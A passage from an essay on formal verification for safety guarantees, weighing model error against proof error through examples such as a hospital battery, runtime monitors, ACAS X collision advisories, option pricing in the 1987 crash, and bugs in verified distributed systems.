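- The spheres do not attract one another, so they cannot condense into a liquid.
- In the Euler equations that Deng and colleagues derive, pressure is simply density times temperature, as in an ideal gas.

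Gao (2025) argues in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* that the theorem does not solve Hilbert's problem, because it covers only dilute gases and leaves out effects that depend on density, such as the cohesion of liquids. The share of the box that the spheres fill is roughly Nb³, or Cb, which shrinks to zero in the first step. This share is about 0.001 for ordinary air and about 0.7 for liquid water. Gao adds that repeated collisions in a dense liquid would destroy the independence that the Boltzmann equation requires.

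Both points are right about liquids, but Gao is too harsh in calling them flaws. Deng and colleagues say that their scaling describes dilute gases, and they claim to have solved Hilbert's problem only by way of Boltzmann's theory. Gao also assumes that a true fluid must be dense, although air is a fluid too. Still, the theorem doesn't justify the flow equations an engineer would use for a liquid-cooled battery pack, and it can't represent coolant that boils. Mathematicians have also tried to derive fluid equations from particle dynamics without Boltzmann's equation, but Kenig reports progress only under extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces.

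### Where a physics library starts

Physlib organises its material by physics, and its rules forbid tying the project to any one axiomatic system, such as an axiomatic version of quantum field theory. A contributor can therefore start from Newton's laws for a car and Maxwell's equations for an antenna, as a physicist would, without deriving either from the core theory. *How I Ended Up Talking Physics with a Theorem Prover*, an Imperial College London blog post about Physlib (then called PhysLean), describes something more ambitious, a library in which every equation follows logically from first principles.

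This makes the library useful much sooner, because contributors can prove things about brakes before anyone has finished deriving friction from quantum mechanics. It also need not hide any assumptions. Reviewers of the project's more experimental tier look for contributions that add no axioms to Lean. A contributor can instead state a physical law as a definition or as a condition of the theorem, where readers can see it.

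But a library built this way doesn't automatically contain the connections in Omohundro's stack. Suppose one contributor proves a theorem about a rigid brake disc and another proves one about a disc that expands when hot. Lean will accept both, even though they describe the same disc differently. An engineer needs a further theorem, one that bounds the difference between the two models, to know when she can safely use the rigid one. Physlib's rules allow such theorems but do not require them.

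### What a derivation adds to a safety claim

Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's (2024) mailing-list post *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, wrote that people can only prove things about formal models. Since all models are wrong to some extent, he found it unclear what such a proof guarantees. Deriving an engineer's model from a deeper one partly addresses this concern by showing how far the two can differ. The engineer still has to ask how well the deeper model describes her machine.

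For the battery pack's liquid cooling, the answer depends on which part of the model she is asking about.

| What the cooling model needs | What a derivation from deeper physics could give | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flow equations | Their form and the conditions under which they hold, though so far not for liquids | Evidence that the pack meets those conditions |
| Error from ignoring individual molecules | A proved limit, if somebody works out the constants | The quantities that appear in the limit |
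| Viscosity of the coolant | A value for an idealised fluid such as hard spheres | Measurements of the actual coolant, including how it ages |
| Temperature and flow at the start | Nothing | Sensor readings |
| What is in the pipes | Nothing | Inspection and records from the factory |

How much the derivation reduces total risk depends on where the model doubt comes from. Let δ₁ be the probability that an approximation between layers fails, δ₂ the probability that a measured value is outside its stated range, and δ₃ the probability that the machine differs from its drawings. If these are the only ways for the model to be wrong, then

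δ ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

A complete derivation from sound laws removes δ₁ and leaves the other two. If the three are 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.4%, the derivation lowers the limit on model doubt from 1% to 0.9%, which is hardly worth years of work. But if the design is so unusual that δ₁ is 5%, the limit falls from 5.9% to 0.9%. Derivations are therefore most valuable where engineers have little experience with a design, or where someone is trying to make an approximation fail.

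Omohundro's best example is an attack called Rowhammer. By repeatedly reading certain memory cells, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells and extract cryptographic keys. In the digital model, reading one cell has no effect on another. A derivation of that model from the chip's electrodynamics would have failed unless it included a condition on how often a program may read the same cells. An engineer attempting the derivation would therefore have found the missing effect without having to think of it first, which is an advantage over measurement.

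It also qualifies the claim by Krentsel and colleagues that reasoning inside a model cannot show that the model includes everything important. If the underlying laws are complete, reasoning from them can show that a neglected effect is small. But the engineer has to apply those laws to a description of the actual chip. How many reads the chip can tolerate depends on its materials and the spacing of its cells, and Omohundro himself notes that the problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed cells more densely. The engineer would still need to test chips from each production line.

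Omohundro is probably right that known laws cover the machines engineers build. Nobody in the thread named an everyday observation that contradicts them, though the sceptic fairly pointed out that many contradictions could go unnoticed because the calculations are too hard. The sceptic is also right that nobody can yet derive most engineering models from those laws with a useful error bound. Short derivations between neighbouring layers, such as from a circuit to its digital model, are much more realistic than deriving a brake model all the way from quantum field theory.

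Much of Omohundro's programme doesn't need the complete chain either. In the same discussion he suggests writing engineers' existing rules for bridges in Lean, so that an AI designer can prove that its bridge follows them. This could catch a beam that is too thin for its load. Confidence in the rules would still come largely from materials tests and the record of earlier bridges, and it would be weaker for an AI design that follows every rule but is unlike any earlier bridge.

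## What richer libraries can add when the model may be wrong

A proof can cover many descriptions of the world at once, as one of Dalrymple's co-authors pointed out in reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. This makes the argument against richer libraries less convincing than it would be if a proof had to assume one exact description. The model must allow for everything the real system might do, but it need not predict what the system will do. For example, a model that specifies only that a battery pack stays below 50 degrees is right whether the pack is at 20 degrees or at 45, and nobody has to measure every cell to use it. Another defender of the framework pointed out that cryptographers and designers of aircraft controllers already rely on guarantees without assuming that their models are entirely accurate. Both defenders would also add a runtime monitor with a safe fallback.

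The co-author limits this claim to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as running an electricity grid, and does not expect it to work for chatbots. One critic still thought it absurd that a model could allow for everything and remain precise enough to prove anything useful. Whether a model can do both depends on the system, and for the hospital's battery we can calculate the trade-off.

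### One proof for many batteries

Suppose the engineer does not know the battery's loss probability q, only that it is at most 0.4. The original certificate, 2⁻ᵐ, fails as soon as q exceeds 1/3. She can use V(m) = (2/3)ᵐ instead. Its average after the next step is

(1 − q)(2/3)ᵐ⁺¹ + q(2/3)ᵐ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵐ × (2/3 + 5q/6).

The last bracket equals 1 when q is 0.4 and is less than 1 when q is smaller, so V cannot rise on average for any battery in the class. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the risk that a battery starting with 10 units ever runs flat is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017.

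The class is larger than it looks, because the calculation takes one step at a time and the proof requires only that the probability of a loss at the next step is at most 0.4, whatever has happened so far. The steps need not be independent, and within that limit the loss probability may change with the season, the charge or the battery's history.

Allowing for a wider class of models weakens the bound. If the true probability is 1/3, the proved bound is 18 times too high. A narrower class would give a better bound, but reality would be more likely to lie outside it. For example, suppose the engineer has watched 1,000 independent steps and a third of them were losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the true probability of a loss were above some limit r, the chance of seeing a share of losses that low would be at most exp(−2000(r − 1/3)²). This is a statement about the data rather than a degree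 of belief, but it can serve as a rough stand-in for the model doubt δ.

| Limit r on the loss probability | Proved bound ε | Rough model doubt δ | ε + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.39 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | 0.134 | Negligible | 0.134 |

With these data the best limit is about 0.39. With 10,000 observations she could lower it to 0.355 and get a total of about 0.003. Better mathematics would not help, because each bound is exact for a battery whose loss probability equals the limit. A proof over a model class therefore lowers δ and raises ε, and for this battery the measurements limit how good the result can be.

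In the most ambitious kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the specification has to hold in every possible world. That leaves no doubt about whether the model is right, but no battery could meet the specification, because in some possible world the battery loses charge at every step.

The class also leaves out the battery's maximum charge, as the original model did, and widening the range of loss probabilities would not have led the engineer to ask about it. If she does think of it, the mathematics is easy. When a battery that holds N units is full, a gain adds no charge, so V can rise on average by up to 0.2 × (2/3)ᴺ in a step. The risk of running flat within T steps is then at most (2/3)¹⁰ + 0.2T(2/3)ᴺ. For a battery that holds 50 units, a year of one-minute steps adds less than 0.0002 to the bound.

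The critic's worry is more serious when the model has to include people. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from a car's path and could run into it at 2 metres per second. The car then has half a second to stop. If its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 3 metres per second (about 11 kilometres per hour) or less, even if it reacts instantly. A model that allows every pedestrian to do anything physically possible would therefore make cars crawl past every pavement. To let them go faster, the engineer has to assume that people rarely run out, and she needs data to know how rarely.

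Biology offers a case in between. To show that a virus can't infect people, Dalrymple's co-author would have researchers check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in, instead of simulating a human body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It is a much smaller task than the one Dickson describes, but it still relies on accurate models of how proteins bind, which have to come from experiments.

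### Sets of probability distributions

The battery has one unknown number at each step. For a more complicated system, an engineer can give a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses the example of a robot whose moves each succeed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After two attempts, the probability that it has moved two places is between 0.36 and 0.81.

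A credal set is a set of distributions that includes its own limits and every mixture of its members. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the upper expectation of a quantity as its largest average over the set. A certificate must then satisfy the condition that the upper expectation of V after the next step does not exceed V's present value. If the set has finitely many corners, the engineer needs to check only those, because the largest average occurs at one of them. For the battery, the corners are q = 0 and q = 0.4.

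Such sets can also replace the exact probabilities in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on chance, the current state and the system's action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of choosing actions that do best in the worst case. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents a method that handles many kinds of set and shows at any point how precise its current answer is.

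*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) uses a common simplification that lets the unknown distribution vary independently for each state and action. Suppose a road is either wet everywhere or dry everywhere. The simplified model also includes roads that are wet only where wetness does the most harm, so the bound remains valid but is more pessimistic than necessary.

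Engineers can sometimes prove a system safe without using probabilities. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, design controllers that keep certain systems safe forever against any disturbance within a fixed range. For disturbances without a limit, they bound the probability of harm over a finite time, including in cases where the exact distribution is unknown. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under a mild condition, a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push it out of. A battery with a maximum charge has no such set, because a long enough run of losses can empty it.

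Proof assistants already contain much of the theory these methods need. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes Mathlib's Markov kernels, which assign a probability distribution to each state. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) added the theorem that constructs the probability distribution of a whole random process from its individual steps. *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020) combined random choices with choices that have no assigned probabilities, in Rocq (then called Coq). *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) pairs each type of certificate with a theorem that states exactly when it implies safety or stability, so that engineers can reuse it.

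*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents a working program, verified in Isabelle, that bounds the probability of reaching a given state. However, the program handles only ordinary Markov decision processes, whose probabilities must be known exactly.

When states are continuous and an opponent picks the worst distribution in the set at each state, the resulting worst-case value can vary so erratically between states that it has no well-defined average. *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization* (2024) handles this with analytic sets, a larger family of sets that still have well-defined probabilities, and a theorem that lets the opponent choose while keeping the averages well defined. Lean now has part of this theory. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) includes a machine-checked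 proof that analytic sets have well-defined probabilities.

An engineer with a certificate can mostly avoid this difficulty, because she doesn't need to find the worst case. She needs to show that V does not rise on average for any process in the class, which takes only the standard theory of random processes. The missing theory matters more if she wants to prove that her bound or her controller is the best possible. She may then have to wait for somebody to extend the library, but she can already prove a weaker bound and take measurements to check whether the real system belongs to the class.

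### Monitors derived from the proof

Reality may still lie outside the class, however wide it is. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives a runtime monitor from the verified model to detect when this happens. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as a way to transfer a safety proof from the model to the real machine.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, divide the work into what happens before and during operation:

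1. The engineer proves the model safe by finding an invariant. This is a condition that holds at the start, survives every round of control and motion, and rules out harm.
2. KeYmaera X takes the question of whether the model could have got from one set of measurements to the next and turns it into a formula of ordinary arithmetic, with a proof that the two are equivalent.
3. While the machine runs, the monitor puts the last two sets of measurements and the controller's decision into the formula. If it is true, the machine has done something the model allows, so the invariant still holds.
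4. If it is false, a fallback controller takes over.

For example, suppose that in a model, a quantity x grows at the rate x² + x. A reading of 2 followed by 3 fits the model, but 2 followed by 1.9 does not, because a positive x can only grow under the model.

A monitor derived from the proof checks a stricter condition than the safety requirement itself. If the requirement is to keep one foot away from other cars, the monitor might check whether the car still has room to stop at its present speed. Monitoring only the one-foot rule would be simpler, but by the time a car breaks it, a collision may be unavoidable.

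The fallback must choose an action that the verified controller was allowed to choose. This works well when the fault is a bad command, because the monitor catches the command before it reaches the brakes, the fallback replaces it, and the original proof applies again.

A monitor with a fallback controller works less well when the physics departs from the model, because the monitor detects the departure only afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant would have survived if the fallback had taken over just before the departure and the physics had then followed the model. In practice, the fallback may take over too late, and the physics may keep departing from the model. If wet leaves halve a car's braking, a monitor that compares speeds every tenth of a second could detect the change almost at once, but no fallback controller can create more grip. The car is safe only if it had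 allowed for wet leaves from the start and left enough room to stop.

Small errors can also build up without triggering an alarm. If a sensor may be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, two readings of a constant speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings therefore accepts 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 in turn. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor tracks the range of possible true speeds. The first two readings put the speed between 0.55 and 0.60, but the third requires a speed of at least 0.70, so the monitor raises an alarm. They tested such monitors in simulations with imperfect sensors, where 94% of the all-clears were correct for a water tank and practically all were correct for train control.

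Random systems are harder to monitor, because a single loss of charge is possible under any model of the battery and so cannot show that the model is wrong. The mathematics behind the certificate can also provide an alarm, based on a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.25 after each loss and by 5/6 after each gain. If the loss probability is at most 0.4, the score cannot rise on average, since 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1. The probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, so an alarm set at 1,000 will rarely go off falsely.

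Suppose the loss probability is really one half. The score takes about 340 steps on average to reach 1,000. If the battery starts with 10 units, the alarm cannot go off in the first 250 steps while any charge remains, and the battery has a 53% chance of running flat in that time. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

The engineer can do much better by monitoring the charge itself. Suppose a backup generator takes three minutes to start and the battery loses at most one unit a minute. If the monitor starts the generator when four units are left, the battery cannot run flat before the generator is running, whatever the loss probability. Dalrymple's co-author recommends a design of this kind, in which an untrusted controller may run the machine only while a simple, trusted one could still bring it back to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps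 and uses no probabilities, but it assumes that the generator starts and the charge sensor is right.

**Unmeasured variables.** When the monitor cannot measure a quantity, it checks whether any possible value would explain the measurements it has. This helps with a noisy sensor, but Mitsch and Platzer assume that no sensor is wrong by more than its stated margin. A charge sensor stuck at 12 units could agree with the battery model for a long time. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, every measurement may fit the model until the collision.

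**Some systems have no safe stopping state.** A DNA synthesiser can stop safely if the monitor detects a problem before the machine has made the sequence. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so in Mitsch and Platzer's example it circles, and the proof has to show that the circle stays clear of other aircraft. A hospital without a generator has no fallback when the power fails.

A guarantee holds only while the model does, and a monitor checks that condition. The critic who doubted that useful models were feasible liked monitoring, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but not to the method. The monitor makes part of δ visible and, if the fallback works, reduces the harm that a wrong model causes, though it does not make the model more accurate. If δ is 1% and the fallback prevents nine out of ten of the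 resulting accidents, the contribution to total risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. A long record without alarms is also some evidence that δ is small. Monitoring is now limited by what sensors can measure and whether the machine has a safe fallback, not by missing library theory, since KeYmaera X could derive such monitors years ago.

### Finding errors before collecting data

Formalisation can also find mistakes before anyone measures anything. The best example is the mistake mentioned earlier, in a result about the stability of two Higgs fields. The Standard Model has one Higgs field, of a type called a doublet, and a popular extension has two. The energy of these fields must have a lower limit, or the model is unstable. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a condition for stability that became a standard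 reference. Tooby-Smith set out to add this condition to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that it was wrong (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

The energy has the form

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k),

where K is a non-negative number that measures the size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that gives their direction. The published condition was that in every direction either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This does ensure that the energy has a lower limit in each direction. It does not ensure that one limit works for all of them.

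In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², which satisfies the condition. Take directions with k₁ = cos s and k₂ = −sin s, for a small positive angle s. The lowest energy in such a direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which works out as

−(1 + cos s) / (4(1 − cos s)).

At s = 0.1 this is about −100, and at s = 0.01 it is about −10,000. The energy therefore has no overall lower limit, and Lean checked that the potential is unstable.

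The same mistake is easy to make with a model class. Proving that each model has a bound doesn't prove that one bound holds for the whole class. For example, the battery's risk of running flat is below 1 for every loss probability below one half, but no single number below 1 is an upper bound on the risk for all of them.

Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper by adding the missing requirement that J₂² be at most some fixed multiple of J₄ wherever J₂ is negative. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later research, because the error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists study only the J₄ term. But he had chosen the paper because he expected it to be easy and correct, and he worries that many other papers contain errors.

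Other projects suggest that most errors are small. *EconCSLib* (2026), which formalises research on economics and computation, reports no fatal mistakes so far but several minor ones, along with unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes an AI system that proved all twelve results in one paper as printed. In another paper, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

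Finding errors of this kind makes ε trustworthy, and may show that its true value is higher than the published one. It does not establish whether nature has two Higgs doublets, so δ stays the same.

Finding hidden assumptions is different, because it lets the engineer know what to measure. *PaperFormalizer* lists every hypothesis of the Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks those the paper never states. For the battery, the list would include the requirement that the probability of a loss is at most 0.4 at every step, whatever has happened so far. An engineer who reads this should think of power cuts. Losses may make up a third of all steps over a year and still come in long runs, since the battery loses charge almost every minute during a cut. A ten-minute cut could empty a battery that started with 10 units. The average she measured was correct, but it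 doesn't show that the probability stays at or below 0.4 at every step.

A formal list of assumptions helps only if someone reads it critically. *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in quantum mechanics, describes formal physics whose hypotheses include the conclusion or a crucial step towards it. Some of formal-mathfin's entries have the same flaw. *AxQM* found examples in two published benchmarks, and argues that physics is especially prone to such errors because its texts use the same words for physical objects and for the mathematics that describes them.

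Richer libraries make this kind of checking easier, but existing libraries already have the mathematics needed for a model as simple as the battery one. The engineer can write down the assumption about losses in an afternoon, and then needs the hospital's records to find out how long its power cuts last.

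## Cases that show which obstacle caused the trouble

The hospital's battery is an invented example, and whoever invents an example decides which obstacle matters in it. Real projects are better evidence, and for each one we can ask whether the necessary mathematics was available, whether the model was right, and what failed.

### Option prices and the crash of 1987

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what options are worth. It assumes that the share price S follows

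dS = μS dt + σS dW,

where μ is the average growth rate and W is a Brownian motion, as in the continuous model of the battery. The volatility σ sets the size of the fluctuations, which are proportional to the price.

The theory also includes a method for avoiding risk. A dealer who has sold a call option holds a fraction of a share, called the delta, and keeps adjusting it as the share price moves. In the model, gains and losses on the shares exactly offset changes in the option's value, so the dealer cannot lose. The theory was complete on paper long before October 1987, and formal-mathfin now contains a machine-checked proof of the hedge and the pricing formula.

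On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by about 20% in a day. In the model, the daily change in the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. If volatility is 20% a year and a year has 252 trading days, the standard deviation for one day is

0.20 / √252 ≈ 0.0126.

A 20% fall changes the logarithm by ln 0.8, or about −0.223, which is 17.7 standard deviations. The probability of a fall that large on any given day is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. Even if markets had traded every day since the Big Bang, about five trillion days, the chance of one such fall would be about 10⁻⁵⁷.

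A poor estimate of volatility cannot explain this. Even if volatility were 40% a year, the same fall would be 8.9 standard deviations, with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still far too small to expect it once in five trillion days. The trouble was the model's structure, which assumes that prices move continuously and volatility never changes. Real prices can jump, and turbulent days tend to cluster.

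A jump also breaks the hedge. Suppose a share costs $100 and a dealer sells a three-month option to buy it at $100. With 20% volatility and no interest, the formula gives a price of $3.99 and a delta of 0.52, so the dealer holds 0.52 of a share as a hedge. If the share drops to $80 before the dealer can trade, the dealer loses $10.40 on the hedge and gains only $3.95 from the fall in the option's value. The net loss is $6.45, about 1.6 times what the dealer charged for the option. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the price passes through every value between $100 and $80 and that the dealer trades all the way down.

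In 1976, eleven years before the crash, Merton had already published a formula for options on shares whose prices jump. To use it, a dealer needs to know how often prices jump and how far, which are facts about markets rather than mathematics. Nobody had used either theory to prove a safety bound, so the crash did not refute one. But a proof assistant would have accepted a derivation of such a bound from the 1973 model, and the bound would have been wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

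Unlike most physical systems, markets react to the models people use in them. Before the crash, many large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall, based on the same theory. In the example above, the delta drops from 0.52 to about 0.01, so anyone following the strategy sells almost all their shares. One small investor can do this without affecting the price, but many large investors selling at once push it down further, which the model does not allow for. People still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

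The crash is a poor guide to modelling steel beams, because a beam doesn't bend differently when engineers adopt a new theory. It is a better guide to modelling machines that work among people, such as self-driving cars.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft already carry. It gives the pilot an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb", when another aircraft comes too close. The designers modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process. A computer then calculated a huge table of scores for each advisory, balancing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alarms. ACAS X therefore resembles AI more than most verified systems do, because nobody wrote its decisions by hand.

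Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to check the table. A direct proof about every entry was out of reach, so they went about it in three steps:

1. For each advisory, they found a safe region, meaning a set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other one.
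2. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that these regions are safe in their model of how aircraft move.
3. They compared the regions with the advisory that the table gives at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points.

In the model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn either, but it can change its vertical speed. ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. The pilot starts to follow an ordinary advisory within five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the limits are three seconds and a third of gravity.

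The proof depends on an assumption about how soon the pilot begins to climb. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second. If a pilot in level flight starts the climb four seconds later than the model allows, the aircraft ends up 100 feet lower than the proof assumes, which is the entire vertical margin.

When Jeannin and colleagues assumed a three-second delay, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the grid points. At these points the table's advisory was outside its safe region, but a different advisory would have been safe. With no delay, the share was 2.4%.

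*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that anyone can check by hand. Two aircraft are flying towards each other and will pass in 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet and the second will descend to 100 feet above the first one's starting height, so they will pass 560 feet apart vertically. But the collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, tells the first pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the two pass only 32 feet apart vertically.

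The proof therefore helped expose bad advice in a real system. In a similar case, the researchers traced the cause largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers began to improve that estimate. However, the ACAS X team had independently found the behaviour in the 20-second example through simulations, so finding it did not require a proof.

Most of the billions of counterexamples arose because Jeannin and colleagues had simplified their model by having the pilot follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. When they allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell by a factor of at least 17, to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how they assumed the pilot would behave. Some of the remaining cases may also be harmless, because the conditions the researchers proved are sufficient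 for safety but not always necessary.

The mathematics for these proofs was available, since the aircraft follow straight lines and parabolas, which KeYmaera could already handle. The original proof still took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that derives the formula for the safe region automatically. Jeannin and colleagues report that most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables, so better automation would have helped them much more than a larger library of formal mathematics.

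Proofs of this kind are also becoming easier to reuse. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the ACAS X safety proof from one formula for the safe region to another with little extra work. The transferred proof still relies on the same assumption about the pilot's reaction time, and reusing the proof does not make that assumption more accurate.

The comparison with the table was a thorough test rather than a proof. It covered only the grid points, but a real aircraft is nearly always between them, where ACAS X interpolates. It also left out turns, sensor errors and encounters with aircraft that have their own collision avoidance systems. The researchers suggested using the safe regions as a runtime monitor that replaces unsafe advisories, but this would protect the aircraft only when the model's assumptions hold.

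In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS, the older system, and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. A proof that assumes pilots obey TCAS does not cover that collision.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers and must keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages are lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

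| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | Chapar's servers relied on every message arriving exactly once, but sent them by a method that can lose or repeat messages |
| Files on disk | 3 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | Verdi's lead server could crash while helping another server that was more than 500,000 requests behind |
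| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's example programs was true by construction, so it could never detect an error |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| The protocol, meaning the rules by which the machines agree | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the verified systems for more than eight months and found none. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they were meant to prevent.

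The 11 bugs in the first three rows involve what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, a small amount of mostly unverified code through which the verified program uses the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about this layer that turned out to be false. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. That is correct, but the guarantee does not apply when the network behaves differently.

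None of the 16 bugs came from a missing theorem, but libraries might still have helped. Fonseca and colleagues think verifying the communication code would have prevented nearly half of the shim-layer bugs, and they call for verified libraries that projects can share. IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs. This supports a version of the first view in which the missing libraries would contain verified software rather than general mathematics.

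Someone must still find out how the unverified parts behave. One of Chapar's bugs came from a standard function in the programming language OCaml. If a message was too long to send, the function kept the first part in memory and could attach it to the next message, which corrupted the stored data. The function's documentation did not mention this, so a formal model based on the documentation would have been wrong too. Fonseca and colleagues discovered the behaviour by testing. Their testing tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

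Wrong assumptions about digital systems caused most of the bugs, even though these systems should be easy to model because people designed the network, the disk and the programming language. However, the developers could fix many of these mistakes permanently with a few lines of code, which is rarely possible for a mistake about wet roads or human cells. The sample is small, and all three systems studied were research prototypes.

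### Two proofs that needed a library first

Some cases also support the first view. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of a space than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74%. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with a long text and a large amount of computer code. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the twelve referees worked on the proof for years before giving up, exhausted. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not verify all the computer calculations.

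In January 2003, Hales announced a project to have a proof assistant check everything. He expected it to take 20 years, but he and a team finished in August 2014. In a mailing list message, Mark described the result as hundreds of thousands of lines of proof script, which expand into billions of elementary steps.

Much of the early work on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture went into building a library of background mathematics. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) reports that, six years after the project started, the library of the proof assistant HOL Light finally matched the background the proof assumed closely, including the geometry of Euclidean space and the theory of volume. Heavy computation was another obstacle. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes a main argument that a single processor can check in about five hours, but that depends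 on three further claims that take far more computation. The project would probably go much faster now that AI can formalise most of a textbook in about a week.

The other case concerns three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

x′ = −10x + 10y
y′ = 28x − y − xz
z′ = −(8/3)z + xy.

Computer pictures show the solutions circling around a butterfly-shaped set, called the Lorenz attractor, without ever settling down or repeating. Solutions that start very close together soon separate. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so the pictures could not prove that the equations behave like this.

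*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proves that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor, using a program that replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the true value. The program divides the possible starting points into small pieces and, for each piece, computes a region that must contain every solution starting there. The intervals account for rounding errors, but a bug in the program could still invalidate the proof.

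Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, verified a program in Isabelle that can certify Tucker's computations. He first needed a formal theory of differential equations, including how their solutions depend on the starting point, and then proofs about the numerical methods and geometry the program uses. Immler calls this a long-term project. It took about six years from 2012, when he and Hölzl formalised the basic existence theorem, and more measurements of real fluids could not have shortened it.

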